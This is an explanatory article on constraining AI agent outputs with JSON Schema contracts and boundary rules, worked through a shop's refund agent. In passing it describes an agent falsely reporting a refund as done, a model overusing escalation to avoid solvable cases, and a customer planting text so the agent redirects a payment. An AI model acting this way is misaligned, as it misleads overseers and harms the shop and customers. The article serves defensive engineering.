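# Schema validation of AI agent outputs as a formal contract

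## What it means to put a contract on an agent's output

Schema validation of agent outputs is a way to control what an AI system can cause other software to do. A team writes a schema, a machine-checkable description of the outputs it will accept from a language model. Ordinary code checks each output against the schema before anything acts on it, rejects any that fail, and logs the rejection. The schema serves as a contract between the model and the software that depends on it. The technique draws on data exchange standards and the theory of program correctness, though that theory needs some changes to fit language models.

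### From text to effect

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text, which cannot move money or delete a file by itself. The ordinary program around the model, called the orchestrator, assembles the request, calls the model, checks the reply and applies the effects. An effect is a change to the agent's environment, such as sending a refund, so looking up an order has no effect in this sense. The orchestrator usually applies effects by running a tool, which is a function such as a database query or a payment call. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for planning agents' actions and enforcing rules on them, distinguishes tools that only read the agent's environment from tools that write to it.

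Song argues in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) that the model's role is to propose, while software outside the model authorizes and executes. The quality of that software matters because 48% of model outputs in 40 popular open-source agents can steer the program or run as code, according to *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp, one of several items in order A-1042, arrived broken. The model replies, "Done, I've refunded the customer."

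A person would take the message "I have refunded the customer" as good news, but it doesn't tell the orchestrator which order was refunded or whether the amount was $18 or $1,800. The message may report a real payment, but the agent could have written the same words without ever calling a payment tool. A programmer could have the orchestrator search for the word "refunded", but "I have not refunded the customer" contains it too.

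Real systems rely on string tests like this. STORM, an open-source research agent that Weng and colleagues examined, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests a "Yes." or a "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval.

The refund agent could instead reply with a small structured object:

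```json
{
  "action": "refund",
  "order_id": "A-1042",
  "amount_cents": 1800,
  "reason": "Lamp arrived broken"
}
```

The sentence reported an action as done, whereas the object is a request for one. The orchestrator makes the payment itself, so it can use the payment provider's response and doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

This object is written in JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines JSON as a text format with four simple kinds of value (strings, numbers, booleans and null) and two compound kinds (arrays and objects). An array is an ordered list of values, and an object is an unordered collection of name/value pairs.

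JSON Schema is a standard language for describing the structure of JSON data and stating which JSON documents are acceptable. The current published version is Draft 2020-12 (Wright, Andrews and colleagues, 2020, *JSON Schema*). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, is preparing a successor. Its August 2026 draft is not yet ready to replace the published version, but its definitions are plainer. A schema describes a set of JSON values by listing rules that determine whether an input belongs to the set (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026, *JSON Schema*). A validator is a program that checks whether an input belongs to the set, and a useful one also reports where the input broke a rule.

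The first version of the refund agent's schema requires all four members. The `action` must be either `refund` or `decline`, `order_id` and `reason` must be strings, and `amount_cents` must be a whole number of at least zero, written in JSON Schema as `{"type": "integer", "minimum": 0}`. A refusal now has its own form, `"action": "decline"` with an amount of 0, so no program will treat it as a payment.

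The schema cannot enforce the rule that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid, because that figure is in the shop's database. Dusseault and colleagues state that a validation keyword must not accept or reject an input based on anything besides the schema and the input itself. A check that needs other information, such as the agent's role, the state of the task or earlier actions, goes into ordinary code and is called a boundary rule. The schema and boundary rules together make up the output contract. When an output fails either part, the orchestrator logs a rejection event, which records that it refused the output, which check failed and why. Dos Santos Filho (2026) describes the aim of such an arrangement as "observable, treatable failures" in *ESAA*, an architecture for software-writing agents.

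### The order of the checks

Suppose order A-1042 came to 4,500 cents, including 1,800 for the lamp. On one run the model produces the object above, and on another it adds a zero, making the amount 18,000. Both outputs go through the same steps.

1. Parse. A JSON parser turns the text into a data structure, and both outputs get through. "Done, I've refunded the customer" would stop here, since it is not JSON.
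2. Schema check. Both outputs conform, because 18,000 is a whole number above zero. An output with `"amount_cents": "18 dollars"` would stop here.
3. Boundary rules. The orchestrator looks up the order and finds a payment of 4,500 cents and no earlier refund. The request for 1,800 passes. The request for 18,000 fails.
4. Record. The orchestrator logs the request for 1,800 as accepted. For the other it writes a rejection event that names the failed rule and gives both figures.
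5. Effect. The orchestrator calls the payment tool for 1,800 cents. The request for 18,000 has no effect on the shop or the customer.

The schema check has to come before the boundary rule because a rule that compares two amounts can crash, or give a meaningless result, if one of them is text. The schema check also takes less work. Dusseault and colleagues point out that a validator needs no outside data, while the boundary rule requires a database query. The record comes before the effect so that, if the orchestrator crashes halfway through a payment, an operator can find the refund in the log and ask the payment provider whether it went through. If the payment came first, a crash could leave a refund paid but not logged.

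Bray recommends that the names within a JSON object be unique, but the format does not require it, and parsers handle duplicates differently. Given an object with two `amount_cents` members, many parsers keep only the last, some report an error, and some return both. If the validator and the payment tool parse the original text with different libraries, the validator may approve one amount and the tool may pay the other. The remedy is to parse the text once, reject duplicate names, and pass the same parsed value to every later step.

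### Where the idea of a contract comes from

The word "contract" comes from software engineering, and behind it stands a piece of logic. In 1969 the computer scientist Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for what a program achieves:

P {Q} R

P and R are statements about the values of variables, and Q is a program. The triple means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For this program the triple reads:

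true {Q} (r < y) ∧ (x = r + y × q)

The precondition "true" places no restriction on the starting values beyond the general assumption that they are nonnegative integers. The postcondition states that the remainder is smaller than the divisor and that x equals the divisor times the quotient, plus the remainder. Hoare proves this in twelve lines from axioms of arithmetic and rules for assignment, sequence and loops. The triple covers only runs that finish. If y = 0, the loop subtracts zero forever, and the triple remains true because there is no result that could violate the postcondition.

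*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) turned such statements into a method for building software, using the programming language Eiffel. Each routine, or callable unit of code, has a precondition that its caller must meet and a postcondition that the routine must ensure. An obligation for one party is usually a benefit for the other. In Meyer's example, a client gives a Paris courier a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. The courier has no obligation if the parcel is too heavy or the client hasn't paid.

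Contracts have two consequences that matter for agents. First, Meyer treats every run-time violation as a bug, in the caller if the precondition failed and in the routine if the postcondition failed. Second, a program built with contracts should contain fewer checks, because a routine must never retest what its precondition already requires. If the postcondition of one call implies the precondition of the next, no test is needed between them.

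### What changes when the component is a model

The refund agent has such a pair of calls. The model's reply supplies an amount, and the payment tool has a precondition that the amount not exceed what the customer paid. Under Meyer's method, the orchestrator could pass the amount to the tool without checking it if the model guaranteed that the amount met this precondition.

A contract on an agent's output does not guarantee that the model will meet it. Hoare's proofs assume that one can, in principle, deduce everything a program will do from its text. Weng and colleagues, who apply Hoare triples to model calls, explain that this assumption fails because code does not fix the model's behaviour, which varies from run to run and can be steered by the input. Testing can sample this behaviour but cannot establish it. They write that the postcondition "holds only where the program checks it". A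 line in the prompt telling the model never to refund more than the customer paid is not a check, because the model can make a mistake or follow contrary text planted in the customer's message.

This reverses Meyer's advice about redundant checks. In its 2001 Eiffel tutorial, Eiffel Software explains that all assertions hold in a system without bugs, so switching off the checks makes no difference. It says that on release it is usually appropriate to switch them all off or keep only the preconditions. A team that followed this advice with the refund agent would eventually pay out 18,000 cents.

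The same tutorial restricts contracts to the relation between two software modules. It excludes erroneous user input, for which it recommends ordinary conditional statements, and a model's reply looks more like user input than like the result of a routine. "Contract" is therefore inaccurate as a description of the mechanism, which consists of ordinary tests that run on every output for as long as the system is in use. But much of the method still applies. The conditions are explicit, and one place in the code is responsible for each. The principle that a routine must either fulfil its contract or fail visibly also applies in full. Eiffel Software considers it the worst way to handle an exception when a routine misses its contract and yet returns to its caller as if it had succeeded. An agent does this when it reports "Done, I've refunded the customer" but no refund has been made.

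The response to a violation also changes. When an Eiffel routine breaks its postcondition, a programmer finds the faulty line and corrects it. A model has no such line, so the orchestrator calls it again, perhaps with the validator's error message added to the request. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) builds such attempts, in which a model repairs the output, into the contract layer itself. Meyer's article contains a close parallel, a routine that must read an integer from a user through an input function the programmer can't control. The routine asks again each time the input is not an integer, and after five failed attempts it reports failure to its caller. For agents, the limit on further attempts after a rejection is called the retry budget.

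### Form, content and conduct

Someone who finds an accepted refund in the log may conclude that the output had the right form, that its content was right, or that the agent behaved well. Acceptance supports these conclusions to very different degrees.

The right form, or structural validity, means that the output parses and conforms to the schema. The parser and the validator settle this completely.

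Right content, or task correctness, means that the values suit the source and the purpose. Suppose the model requests a refund of 4,500 cents, the price of the whole order, when only the lamp broke. The output conforms to the schema and passes the boundary rule, because the customer did pay 4,500 cents, but it is a wrong-but-valid output that loses the shop 2,700 cents. The 2025 contract-layer paper suggests that an output satisfying a contract can be seen as a constructive proof of the specification the contract embodies. That proof covers only what the contract specifies, and the refund contract does not mention the price of the lamp. A rule comparing the refund with the price of the damaged item would catch this case, but someone would have to think of writing it. In the systems that Weng and colleagues studied, programs more often checked whether a reply parsed than whether, for example,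 the action it proposed was among those on offer.

Good conduct concerns how the agent arrived at its output and what else it did on the way. An agent can request the correct 1,800 cents by guessing the price of a lamp without opening the order, or because the customer's message contained a hidden instruction to do so. The evidence is in the trace, the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results, which a check on the final object does not examine. Song therefore grades the whole run and assigns it to one of five classes. The most severe class is prohibited actions, which include unauthorized tool calls and leaks of personal data, and it ranks above incorrect conclusions. An agent that refunded the right customer the right sum but also sent another customer's address to a stranger would fall into this class.

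## Writing the schema

The value of a structurally valid output depends on how tightly the schema constrains it. The refund schema described so far would accept an `order_id` of `"the lamp one"`, a refund of $10 million and a reason tens of thousands of words long.

### Version 1, keyword by keyword

A schema restricts values through keywords, the most basic of which is `type`. The validation part of the Draft 2020-12 specification allows `type` to name any of JSON's six primitive types, or `integer` (JSON Schema, 2020). The refund output as a whole has the type `object`. Within an object, `properties` gives a schema for each named member, and `required` lists the members that must be present.

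`enum` lists the permitted values, which suits `action`. `const` permits exactly one value, which suits a new member, `version`, that records the schema version the output follows.

`minimum` and `maximum` set inclusive bounds on a number. If the shop requires a person's approval for refunds over $500, the schema can set a `maximum` of 50,000 on `amount_cents`, but the mistaken request for 18,000 cents would still conform.

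`minLength` and `maxLength` limit the number of characters in a string, and `pattern` requires the string to match a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text. For example, `^A-[0-9]{4}$` matches a capital A, a hyphen and four digits. The 500-character limit on `reason` is a guess, which the team can replace once it can see from its log how long real reasons are.

`$defs` stores schemas under names, and `$ref` applies a stored schema by pointing to its location. The order number has its own entry in `$defs` because version 2 will use it in three places.

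```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "version": { "const": 1 },
    "action": { "enum": ["refund", "decline"] },
    "order_id": { "$ref": "#/$defs/order_id" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50000 },
    "reason": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 500 }
  },
  "required": ["version", "action", "order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
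  "additionalProperties": false,
  "$defs": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$", "maxLength": 6 }
  }
}
```

A deployed copy also carries a `$schema` keyword, whose value is the address that identifies Draft 2020-12. A validator accepts this output:

```json
{"version": 1, "action": "refund", "order_id": "A-1042",
 "amount_cents": 1800, "reason": "Lamp arrived broken"}
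```

It refuses each of these:

```json
{"version": 1, "action": "refund", "order_id": "A-1042",
 "amount_cents": 18.50, "reason": "Lamp arrived broken"}

{"version": 1, "action": "refund", "order_id": "order A-1042",
 "amount_cents": 1800, "reason": "Lamp arrived broken"}

{"version": 1, "action": "refund", "order_id": "A-1042",
 "amount_cents": 1800}
```

The amount 18.50 is not a whole number, probably because the model wrote dollars. The order number that starts with "order" fails the pattern and is too long. The output without a reason fails `required`.

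The validator rejected the dollar amount only by luck. If the model had written `18.00`, the output would have passed, because Dusseault and colleagues treat numbers with the same mathematical value as equal, regardless of trailing zeros. The amount would have counted as the integer 18, and the customer would have received 18 cents instead of 18 dollars. No numeric bound can prevent this in a shop that sometimes refunds small sums, so the remedy is a boundary rule that looks up the price.

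### Defaults that let outputs through

A schema rejects a value only if one of its keywords does, so the empty schema `{}` accepts every JSON value. Several keywords exclude less than their names suggest.

Most schema keywords apply to one type of value and ignore all others. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) writes out the language's rules in formal logic, and in those rules `minimum` is true of anything that is not a number. Without `"type": "integer"`, the bounds on `amount_cents` would accept `"everything she paid"`. The effect is worse at the top level. `properties`, `required` and `additionalProperties` all ignore values that are not objects, so without `"type": "object"` the validator would accept a bare JSON string such as `"Done, I've refunded the customer"`. Stating a type wherever a keyword depends on one prevents both errors.

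Declaring a member under `properties` does not make it compulsory. Attouche and colleagues give a schema for trees that declares the members `data` and `children`, and show that it accepts an object whose only members are `daat` and `hcilreden`. Without `required`, the refund schema would accept `{"action": "refund"}`. If the payment code treats a missing amount as a refund of the whole order, the shop refunds 4,500 cents for an 1,800-cent lamp. Listing the members under `required` makes the schema reject any object that lacks one of them.

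The misspelt tree also passes because JSON Schema allows undeclared members. Suppose the payment tool takes an optional `refund_to` argument that the schema's author had never heard of. Without `additionalProperties`, this output conforms:

```json
{"version": 1, "action": "refund", "order_id": "A-1042",
 "amount_cents": 1800, "reason": "Lamp arrived broken",
 "refund_to": "card ending 9921"}
```

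If a customer plants a card number in a message, the agent may copy it into its output as an extra field. An orchestrator that passes the whole object to the payment tool then lets the customer redirect the payment. Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` makes validation reject the object because the schema doesn't define that field. *Foundations of JSON Schema* (Pezoa, Reutter and colleagues, 2016) combines this setting with `required` in a schema for weather service requests, so that each request must contain a country and a city and nothing else.

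A `pattern` succeeds if it matches anywhere in the string. Without the anchors `^` and `$`, which tie it to the start and end, `A-[0-9]{4}` accepts both `"A-10429"` and `"any order except A-1042"`. Pezoa and colleagues instead define a match as covering the whole string, and their example pattern for addresses at ciws.cl has no anchors, so a validator that follows the standard would also accept `admin@ciws.cl.example`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so the order number has a `maxLength` of 6 as well, to reject `"A-1042\n"`, which would pass the anchored pattern.

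The `format` keyword names a kind of string, such as `date` or `email`. Dusseault and colleagues describe it as primarily an annotation that validators may choose to enforce, though many schema writers assume that validators always check it. In jsonschema, a widely used Python validator, the check runs only if the programmer supplies a format checker. A schema with `"purchase_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}` can therefore accept `"last Tuesday"`.

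Turning on format checking may not be enough, because validators don't always follow the standards that define the formats. In August 2026, JSON Schema's blog described a project that tested every format value against its standard, found errors in validators and led to 130 merged pull requests. A pattern requiring four, two and two digits rejects "last Tuesday" in every validator, but it also accepts 31 February. If a date matters, ordinary code should parse the string.

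A misspelt keyword has no effect. If someone writes `"maxium": 50000`, the validator accepts a refund of 90,000,000 cents without a warning. JSON Schema (2023) confirms that the rule in every published version is to ignore unrecognised keywords, which many users liked because it let them put notes in their schemas. The standard meta-schema, a schema for checking other schemas, also permits unknown keywords, so it doesn't catch the mistake. Some validators have a strict mode that rejects them, and Ajv, a JavaScript validator, uses it by default. A team can also write a stricter meta-schema and check the refund schema against it after every edit.

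### Requirements that depend on the action

Version 1 applies the same rules to both actions, which causes two problems. It accepts a `decline` with an amount of 1,800, and code that looked only at the amount would pay it. It also gives the model no way to say that it lacks information. Suppose the customer mentions no order number and the agent's search finds none. Both actions require a correctly formatted order number, so the model can conform only by making one up. Rejecting its first attempt and asking again would also push it to make one up.

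Version 2 therefore adds an action, `escalate`, which passes the case to a person. Its `cause` records whether the agent didn't know something, lacked the authority to act or ran into a broken tool. A `decline` still means that the agent considered the claim and turned it down. The distinction matters because the orchestrator answers the customer after a decline but puts an escalation in a queue.

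```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "version": { "const": 2 },
    "reason": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 500 }
  },
  "required": ["version", "action", "reason"],
  "oneOf": [
    {
      "properties": {
        "action": { "const": "refund" },
        "order_id": { "$ref": "#/$defs/order_id" },
        "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000 }
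      },
      "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents"]
    },
    {
      "properties": {
        "action": { "const": "decline" },
        "order_id": { "$ref": "#/$defs/order_id" }
      },
      "required": ["order_id"]
    },
    {
      "properties": {
        "action": { "const": "escalate" },
        "cause": { "enum": ["missing_information", "not_permitted", "tool_failure"] },
        "order_id": { "$ref": "#/$defs/order_id" }
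      },
      "required": ["cause"]
    }
  ],
  "unevaluatedProperties": false,
  "$defs": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$", "maxLength": 6 }
  }
}
```

`oneOf` accepts a value that satisfies exactly one of the listed schemas. Each branch fixes `action` to a different constant, so the value of `action` determines which branch applies, and no output can satisfy two. A refund now needs an amount of at least one cent, and the order number is optional for an escalation.

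An alternative is the pair `if` and `then`, which applies a schema only to values that satisfy a condition:

```json
{
  "if": {
    "properties": { "action": { "const": "refund" } },
    "required": ["action"]
  },
  "then": { "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents"] }
}
```

The `required` inside the condition is necessary because an object with no `action` would otherwise satisfy it. The construction works well for one exception to a general rule, but with a set of actions, an unforeseen value triggers nothing. If the model writes `"Refund"` with a capital letter, the condition is false and the amount becomes optional, unless another keyword restricts the action. Under `oneOf`, the same output matches no branch, so the validator rejects it.

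`dependentRequired` is simpler and weaker. Setting it to `{"amount_cents": ["order_id"]}` requires any output that contains an amount to also contain an order number. It checks only whether a member is present, so it cannot distinguish a refund from a decline.

The last safeguard in version 2 is `unevaluatedProperties`. Version 1 used `additionalProperties`, but that keyword accounts only for members declared in the same schema object. At the top level of version 2, it would allow `version` and `reason` but reject everything else, including the required `action`, so no output could pass. Moving it into the branches would also fail, because each branch would reject `version` and `reason`. Authors using older drafts had to repeat every shared member in every branch.

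Attouche and colleagues define precisely how the newer keyword avoids this. In their notation, applying a schema to a value returns a pair (r, κ), where r is true or false and κ is the set of the value's members that the schema has evaluated. `properties` adds the declared members it finds to κ. A keyword that combines schemas returns the union of their sets, but a schema that fails returns the empty set. `unevaluatedProperties` comes last and applies its own schema to every member outside κ. When that schema is `false`, any such member makes validation fail.

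The rule about failed schemas is what stops a decline from carrying an amount:

```json
{"version": 2, "action": "decline", "order_id": "A-1042",
 "amount_cents": 1800, "reason": "Outside the return period"}
```

The `refund` branch declares `amount_cents`, but both it and the `escalate` branch fail on the action and return nothing. The `decline` branch succeeds and returns {action, order_id}, and the top level adds {version, reason}. Neither set includes `amount_cents`, so the validator rejects the output.

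Deciding how many members to require takes judgement, because each one is another value the model may invent and another reason to reject an otherwise usable output. A member belongs in `required` if a program acts on it or a person needs it to review the case. `reason` is a doubtful case, since no program reads it and a refund with an overlong reason may still be the right refund. The shop requires it because its staff read the log.

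Where a member must be present but its value may be unknown, the schema can allow `null`, as in `"type": ["string", "null"]`. An explicit `null` is clearer than an omission, which might just be a mistake. However, the model can also use `null`, or another such option like `escalate`, to avoid cases it could have solved. Constant tags make this easy to monitor, since the team can count how often `escalate` appears.

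### Changing the schema later

When version 2 goes into use, the shop's log already contains version 1 outputs. A stored decline has `"version": 1` and an amount of 0, and version 2 rejects both values, even though the output was correct when the model wrote it.

The shop should therefore keep every schema it has used, never edit one after release, and check each stored output against the version named in it. If a program needs all the records in one form, a conversion script can drop the zero amounts and write new copies, leaving the originals as evidence of what the model produced. The `version` member also helps if someone updates the schema but not the prompt, because the model keeps writing 1 and the validator rejects its outputs immediately.

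Adding an optional member leaves old outputs valid under the new schema, but a program still using the old schema will reject new outputs that contain it. Lowering a maximum keeps new outputs valid under the old schema but invalidates old outputs that exceed the new limit. Stored outputs are sure to stay valid if the new schema accepts everything the old one did.

No practical tool can determine compatibility for every pair of schemas. Bourhis, Reutter and colleagues showed in *JSON* (2017) that, for older drafts, deciding whether any document satisfies a given schema can take exponential time, and comparing two schemas is at least as hard. Attouche and colleagues list comparison as an open problem for current versions. A team can instead validate its logged outputs against the new schema, ignoring the version number, and see which ones fail. This finds only incompatibilities that appear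 in the log.

The standard changes too. JSON Schema's *Moving Toward a Stable Spec* (2025) acknowledges that a schema written for the previous version, 2019-09, could validate completely differently under 2020-12. For example, 2019-09 used an array of schemas under `items` to validate elements by position, while 2020-12 uses `prefixItems`. The `$schema` keyword exists to identify which version's rules the validator should apply.

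By mid-November 2026, JSON Schema's blog had announced no newer version. In its next release, the project plans to remove two of the traps described above. Validators would check `format` by default, because users expect them to, and would accept unknown keywords only if they began with `x-`.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is handling formal standardisation separately. It approved a JSON Schema working group on 30 April 2026 (IETF, *JSON Schema (jsonschema)*, 2026), and the group's charter sets May 2027 as the date for requesting publication as a Proposed Standard. JSON Schema (2026) described the group's draft in July as little more than an edit of 2020-12, with the project's own later changes still to be discussed. The refund schema uses neither `format` nor unknown keywords, so the planned changes to them would not affect it.

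### The cost of validation

A schema is of little use as a contract if validators interpret it differently, as they did for years. Pezoa and colleagues tested five validators on four schemas that the draft of the time permitted but did not fully define. All five validators passed the official test suite, yet no two agreed on all four schemas. Three accepted a document under a schema that required it to be both an integer and a string. In response, the researchers wrote the first formal definition of the schema language. Attouche and colleagues formally defined Draft 2020-12 and turned their rules directly into a program. It passed all but 14 of the 1,210 official tests, and those 14 used features it did not support.

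A formal definition also lets researchers prove limits on how long validation takes. Pezoa and colleagues proved that for the older Draft-04, the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Bourhis and colleagues gave a bound of O(|J|²|S|), which is quadratic in the document size |J| and linear in the schema size |S|.

Draft 2020-12 no longer offers this guarantee. Attouche and colleagues proved that its validation problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. The `$dynamicRef` feature alone causes this difficulty. An ordinary `$ref` always leads to the same schema, but the target of a `$dynamicRef` depends on which schemas the validator has already passed through.

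The proof turns logical formulas into schemas. Take the formula ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ((x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂)), which means that for each truth value of x₁, x₂ can take the same value. Each variable gets two small schemas, one for true and one for false. "For all" becomes `allOf`, which requires validation to succeed through both schemas, and "there exists" becomes `anyOf`, which requires success through at least one. The validator's path through these schemas records the value chosen for each variable, and the dynamic references look up those values. With n variables there are 2ⁿ paths, and the same piece of schema can have a different meaning on each.

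Attouche and colleagues also timed validators on schemas of this kind, always with the trivial document `null` as input. Their own validator became impractically slow on a dynamic schema of fewer than 250 lines, but stayed fast when ordinary references replaced the dynamic ones. The other validators, 16 open-source and one academic, appeared to take exponential time even without dynamic references. An installed validator may therefore be slow even when a fast method has been proven to exist. These schemas were artificial and designed to be difficult, and the researchers make no claim about everyday ones.

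Validating an agent's output is easier than the general result suggests. The team writes the schema and the model writes only the output. With the schema fixed, validation takes polynomial time in the size of the output, even with dynamic references, and the refund schema has no dynamic references. The team should still time its validator on the largest output it will accept and avoid patterns with nested repetition, such as `^([a-z]+)+$`, because many regular-expression engines can take exponential time to reject a string that almost matches one.

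A `$ref` can point to a schema on someone else's server. Whoever controls that server can change the shop's contract without the shop noticing, and an outage can stop every refund. The standards do not define fetching, so Attouche and colleagues had to leave it out of their formal rules. Copying the external schema into `$defs` gives the same validation result without the fetch, so the team can then switch off network access in the validator.

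References within a schema can also loop. Bourhis and colleagues point out that combining recursion with negation makes it hard to define what a schema means. A schema defined as "not this schema" would accept a value exactly when it rejected it, so they allow only well-formed schemas, which exclude such definitions. Legitimate recursion, as in the schema for trees, lets a model nest an output as deeply as its length allows. Many parsers and validators call themselves once for each level of nesting, so a deeply nested output can exhaust their stack space and crash them. Version 2 contains no recursion, but the parser runs before the validator and will try to read whatever the model produced. The orchestrator therefore needs to limit the length of the text before parsing and set a maximum nesting depth in the parser.

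## Adding the rules a schema cannot express

On Monday the refund agent requests 1,800 cents for order A-1042, and the shop pays. On Tuesday the agent sends the same object again. The shop should refuse the second request, but no schema can accept the first and reject the second, because identical inputs always get the same result. Dusseault and colleagues mention that a separate step could query outside data, but they leave that step out of their draft's scope.

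Droettboom (2023) explains in *Understanding JSON Schema* that this limit exists because a schema is itself data and cannot contain arbitrary code. Checking a complex format will therefore probably take two phases, in which the schema checks structure and a program in a general-purpose language checks meaning. A few of the rules that need the second phase concern only the output. For example, if a refund listed several items and a total, JSON Schema could not require the total to equal the sum of the item amounts. The others are boundary rules, which depend on facts outside the output.

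### Four rules for a refund

Version 2 of the refund schema leaves four questions open. The orchestrator should settle them in this order:

| | Question | Data the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the order exist? | The shop's order records |
| 2 | May this agent refund it? | The agent's role, the customer it is serving and the order's owner |
| 3 | Is the request a duplicate? | A key that identifies the request, and a record of accepted requests |
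| 4 | Has the shop already refunded the order? | The refund records and the amount the customer paid |

In the pseudocode below, `output` is the parsed object and `session` holds facts that the orchestrator established itself, such as which customer logged in. Each `find` returns a record or `NONE`. If the lookup itself fails, the check stops and the case goes to a person.

```text
check_refund(output, session):

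  # 1. Does the order exist?
  order = orders.find(output.order_id)
  if order is NONE:                              reject "no such order"

  # 2. May this agent refund it?
  if "refund" not in permissions[session.role]:  reject "role may not refund"
  if order.customer != session.customer:         reject "another customer's order"

  # 3. Is the request a duplicate?
  earlier = accepted_requests.find(session.request_key)
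  if earlier is not NONE:
      if earlier has the same order and amount:  return earlier.result
      otherwise:                                 reject "key already used"

  # 4. Has the shop already refunded the order?
  if refunds.find(output.order_id) is not NONE:  reject "already refunded"
  if output.amount_cents > order.paid_cents:     reject "more than the customer paid"

  accept
```

Rule 1 comes first because rule 2 needs the order's owner. Rule 2 comes before rule 3 because a duplicate gets the result of the earlier request, which an unauthorised agent should not receive. Rule 3 comes before rule 4 because a payment can succeed but the reply get lost. When the orchestrator tries again, rule 3 finds the first request and returns its result. If rule 4 ran first, it would reject the request as already refunded, and the agent might tell the customer that the refund had failed.

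The log should record "no such order" and "another customer's order" as separate errors, but the model should get the same message for both. The shop's format allows only 10,000 order numbers, so a customer who got different answers for the two cases could find the real numbers by trying them.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Paying a refund is not idempotent by itself, but the key in rule 3 makes it so. The orchestrator has to create the key when it opens the customer's case and reuse it for every retry. A key written by the model could change between attempts, and so could a key computed from the output's text, since the model may write "Lamp arrived broken" once and "The lamp was broken" the next time. For the same reason, the rule compares only the order and the amount. Song puts such keys in the messages one agent sends to hand work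 to another.

Rule 4 rejects any second refund on an order. A milder rule would limit total refunds to the 4,500 cents that the customer paid, but it would let the shop refund the lamp twice, because those two refunds total only 3,600 cents. Version 2 has no member that identifies the damaged item, so the rule cannot distinguish a second refund for the lamp from a first refund for something else. The shop can add that member in version 3 or have a person handle second refunds.

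All four rules go wrong if the code treats a failed lookup as an answer. If the refund database times out and the code reads the missing reply as "no refund", the shop pays twice. Song gives each piece of required evidence one of four statuses: resolved with a value, empty match, lookup error or stale. By default, the agent can go ahead only with the first. An empty match means the lookup worked and found nothing, but this shows that no record exists only if the source covers the case. For example, an order table that the shop copies once a night won't include an order from this morning.

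### The gap between checking and paying

The customer with the broken lamp writes two emails an hour apart. Each email opens a separate case with its own key, and two copies of the orchestrator process the cases at the same moment.

1. The first copy looks for a refund on A-1042 and finds none.
2. The second copy looks and finds none.
3. The first copy pays 1,800 cents.
4. The second copy pays 1,800 cents.

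Both copies followed every rule. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race: a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old one. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens with agents that restart jobs, delete files and change access rights. The causes they name include other actors changing the same data, database copies that lag behind the original, and replies that time out after the change has gone through. Human approval lengthens the gap between the check and the action. If an employee approves a refund three hours after the agent requested it, the orchestrator needs to run the rules again before it pays.

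According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first dedicated study of this race in language-model agents. It introduced a benchmark of 66 tasks and combined three countermeasures: rewriting the user's request, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools. Together they cut the rate of such flaws in executed runs from 12% to 8%, which is still far too high for payments. In the rewriting step, a model rephrases "check first, then act" as a single step, or as an instruction to confirm the state immediately before acting, but the agent may fail to follow the rewritten request.

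A database can enforce what the rewritten request only asks for:

```text
begin transaction
    lock order A-1042
    run rules 1 to 4
    write a refund record with status "pending"
commit
pay, giving the request key to the payment provider
change the status to "paid"
```

The lock makes the second copy of the request wait. Rule 4 then rejects it because a pending record already exists. The payment happens at another company, outside the transaction, so the pending record has to represent it. If the provider's reply never arrives, the record stays pending, and the orchestrator must check that key with the provider before trying again. Rule 3 must likewise report a pending refund as pending, since nobody yet knows whether the money moved.

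Some systems use a version number instead. Each change to the order raises the number, and the write goes through only if the number is the same as when the agent read the order. This is safe but blocks some valid writes. If a colleague adds a delivery note to A-1042, the refund fails although nothing relevant has changed. Zheng and colleagues compare version checks with checks that re-evaluate the governing facts at the moment of the write, as running the four rules inside the transaction does. Their system, ShiftGuard, pairs harmless changes with harmful ones, replays the same proposals under each policy and evaluates the lasting effects.

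### ESAA

Dos Santos Filho built an architecture, Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents (ESAA), around rules of this sort. Its agents write software. In event sourcing, a program adds every change to a log, never edits past entries, and works out the current state by going through the log from the beginning. ESAA keeps the log in `activity.jsonl` and the resulting list of tasks in `roadmap.json`.

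An ESAA agent cannot write files. It may emit only `agent.result`, which proposes file changes, or `issue.report`, which describes a defect. The orchestrator does all the writing, in six steps:

1. It checks the output against a JSON Schema and the boundary rules.
2. If the output fails, it logs an `output.rejected` event.
3. Otherwise it writes the proposed files.
4. It appends the events to the log.
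5. It recomputes the task list.
6. It replays the log and compares hashes.

Contract files set the permitted actions for specification, implementation and quality assurance (QA) tasks. An `output.rejected` event covers a breach of the schema, a boundary, authority or idempotency. For example, an undeclared member would breach the schema, and a specification task that edited source code would cross a boundary. An agent that submitted another agent's task would lack authority, and one that sent the same result twice would breach idempotency. Completed tasks stay completed, and a defect found later gets a new task.

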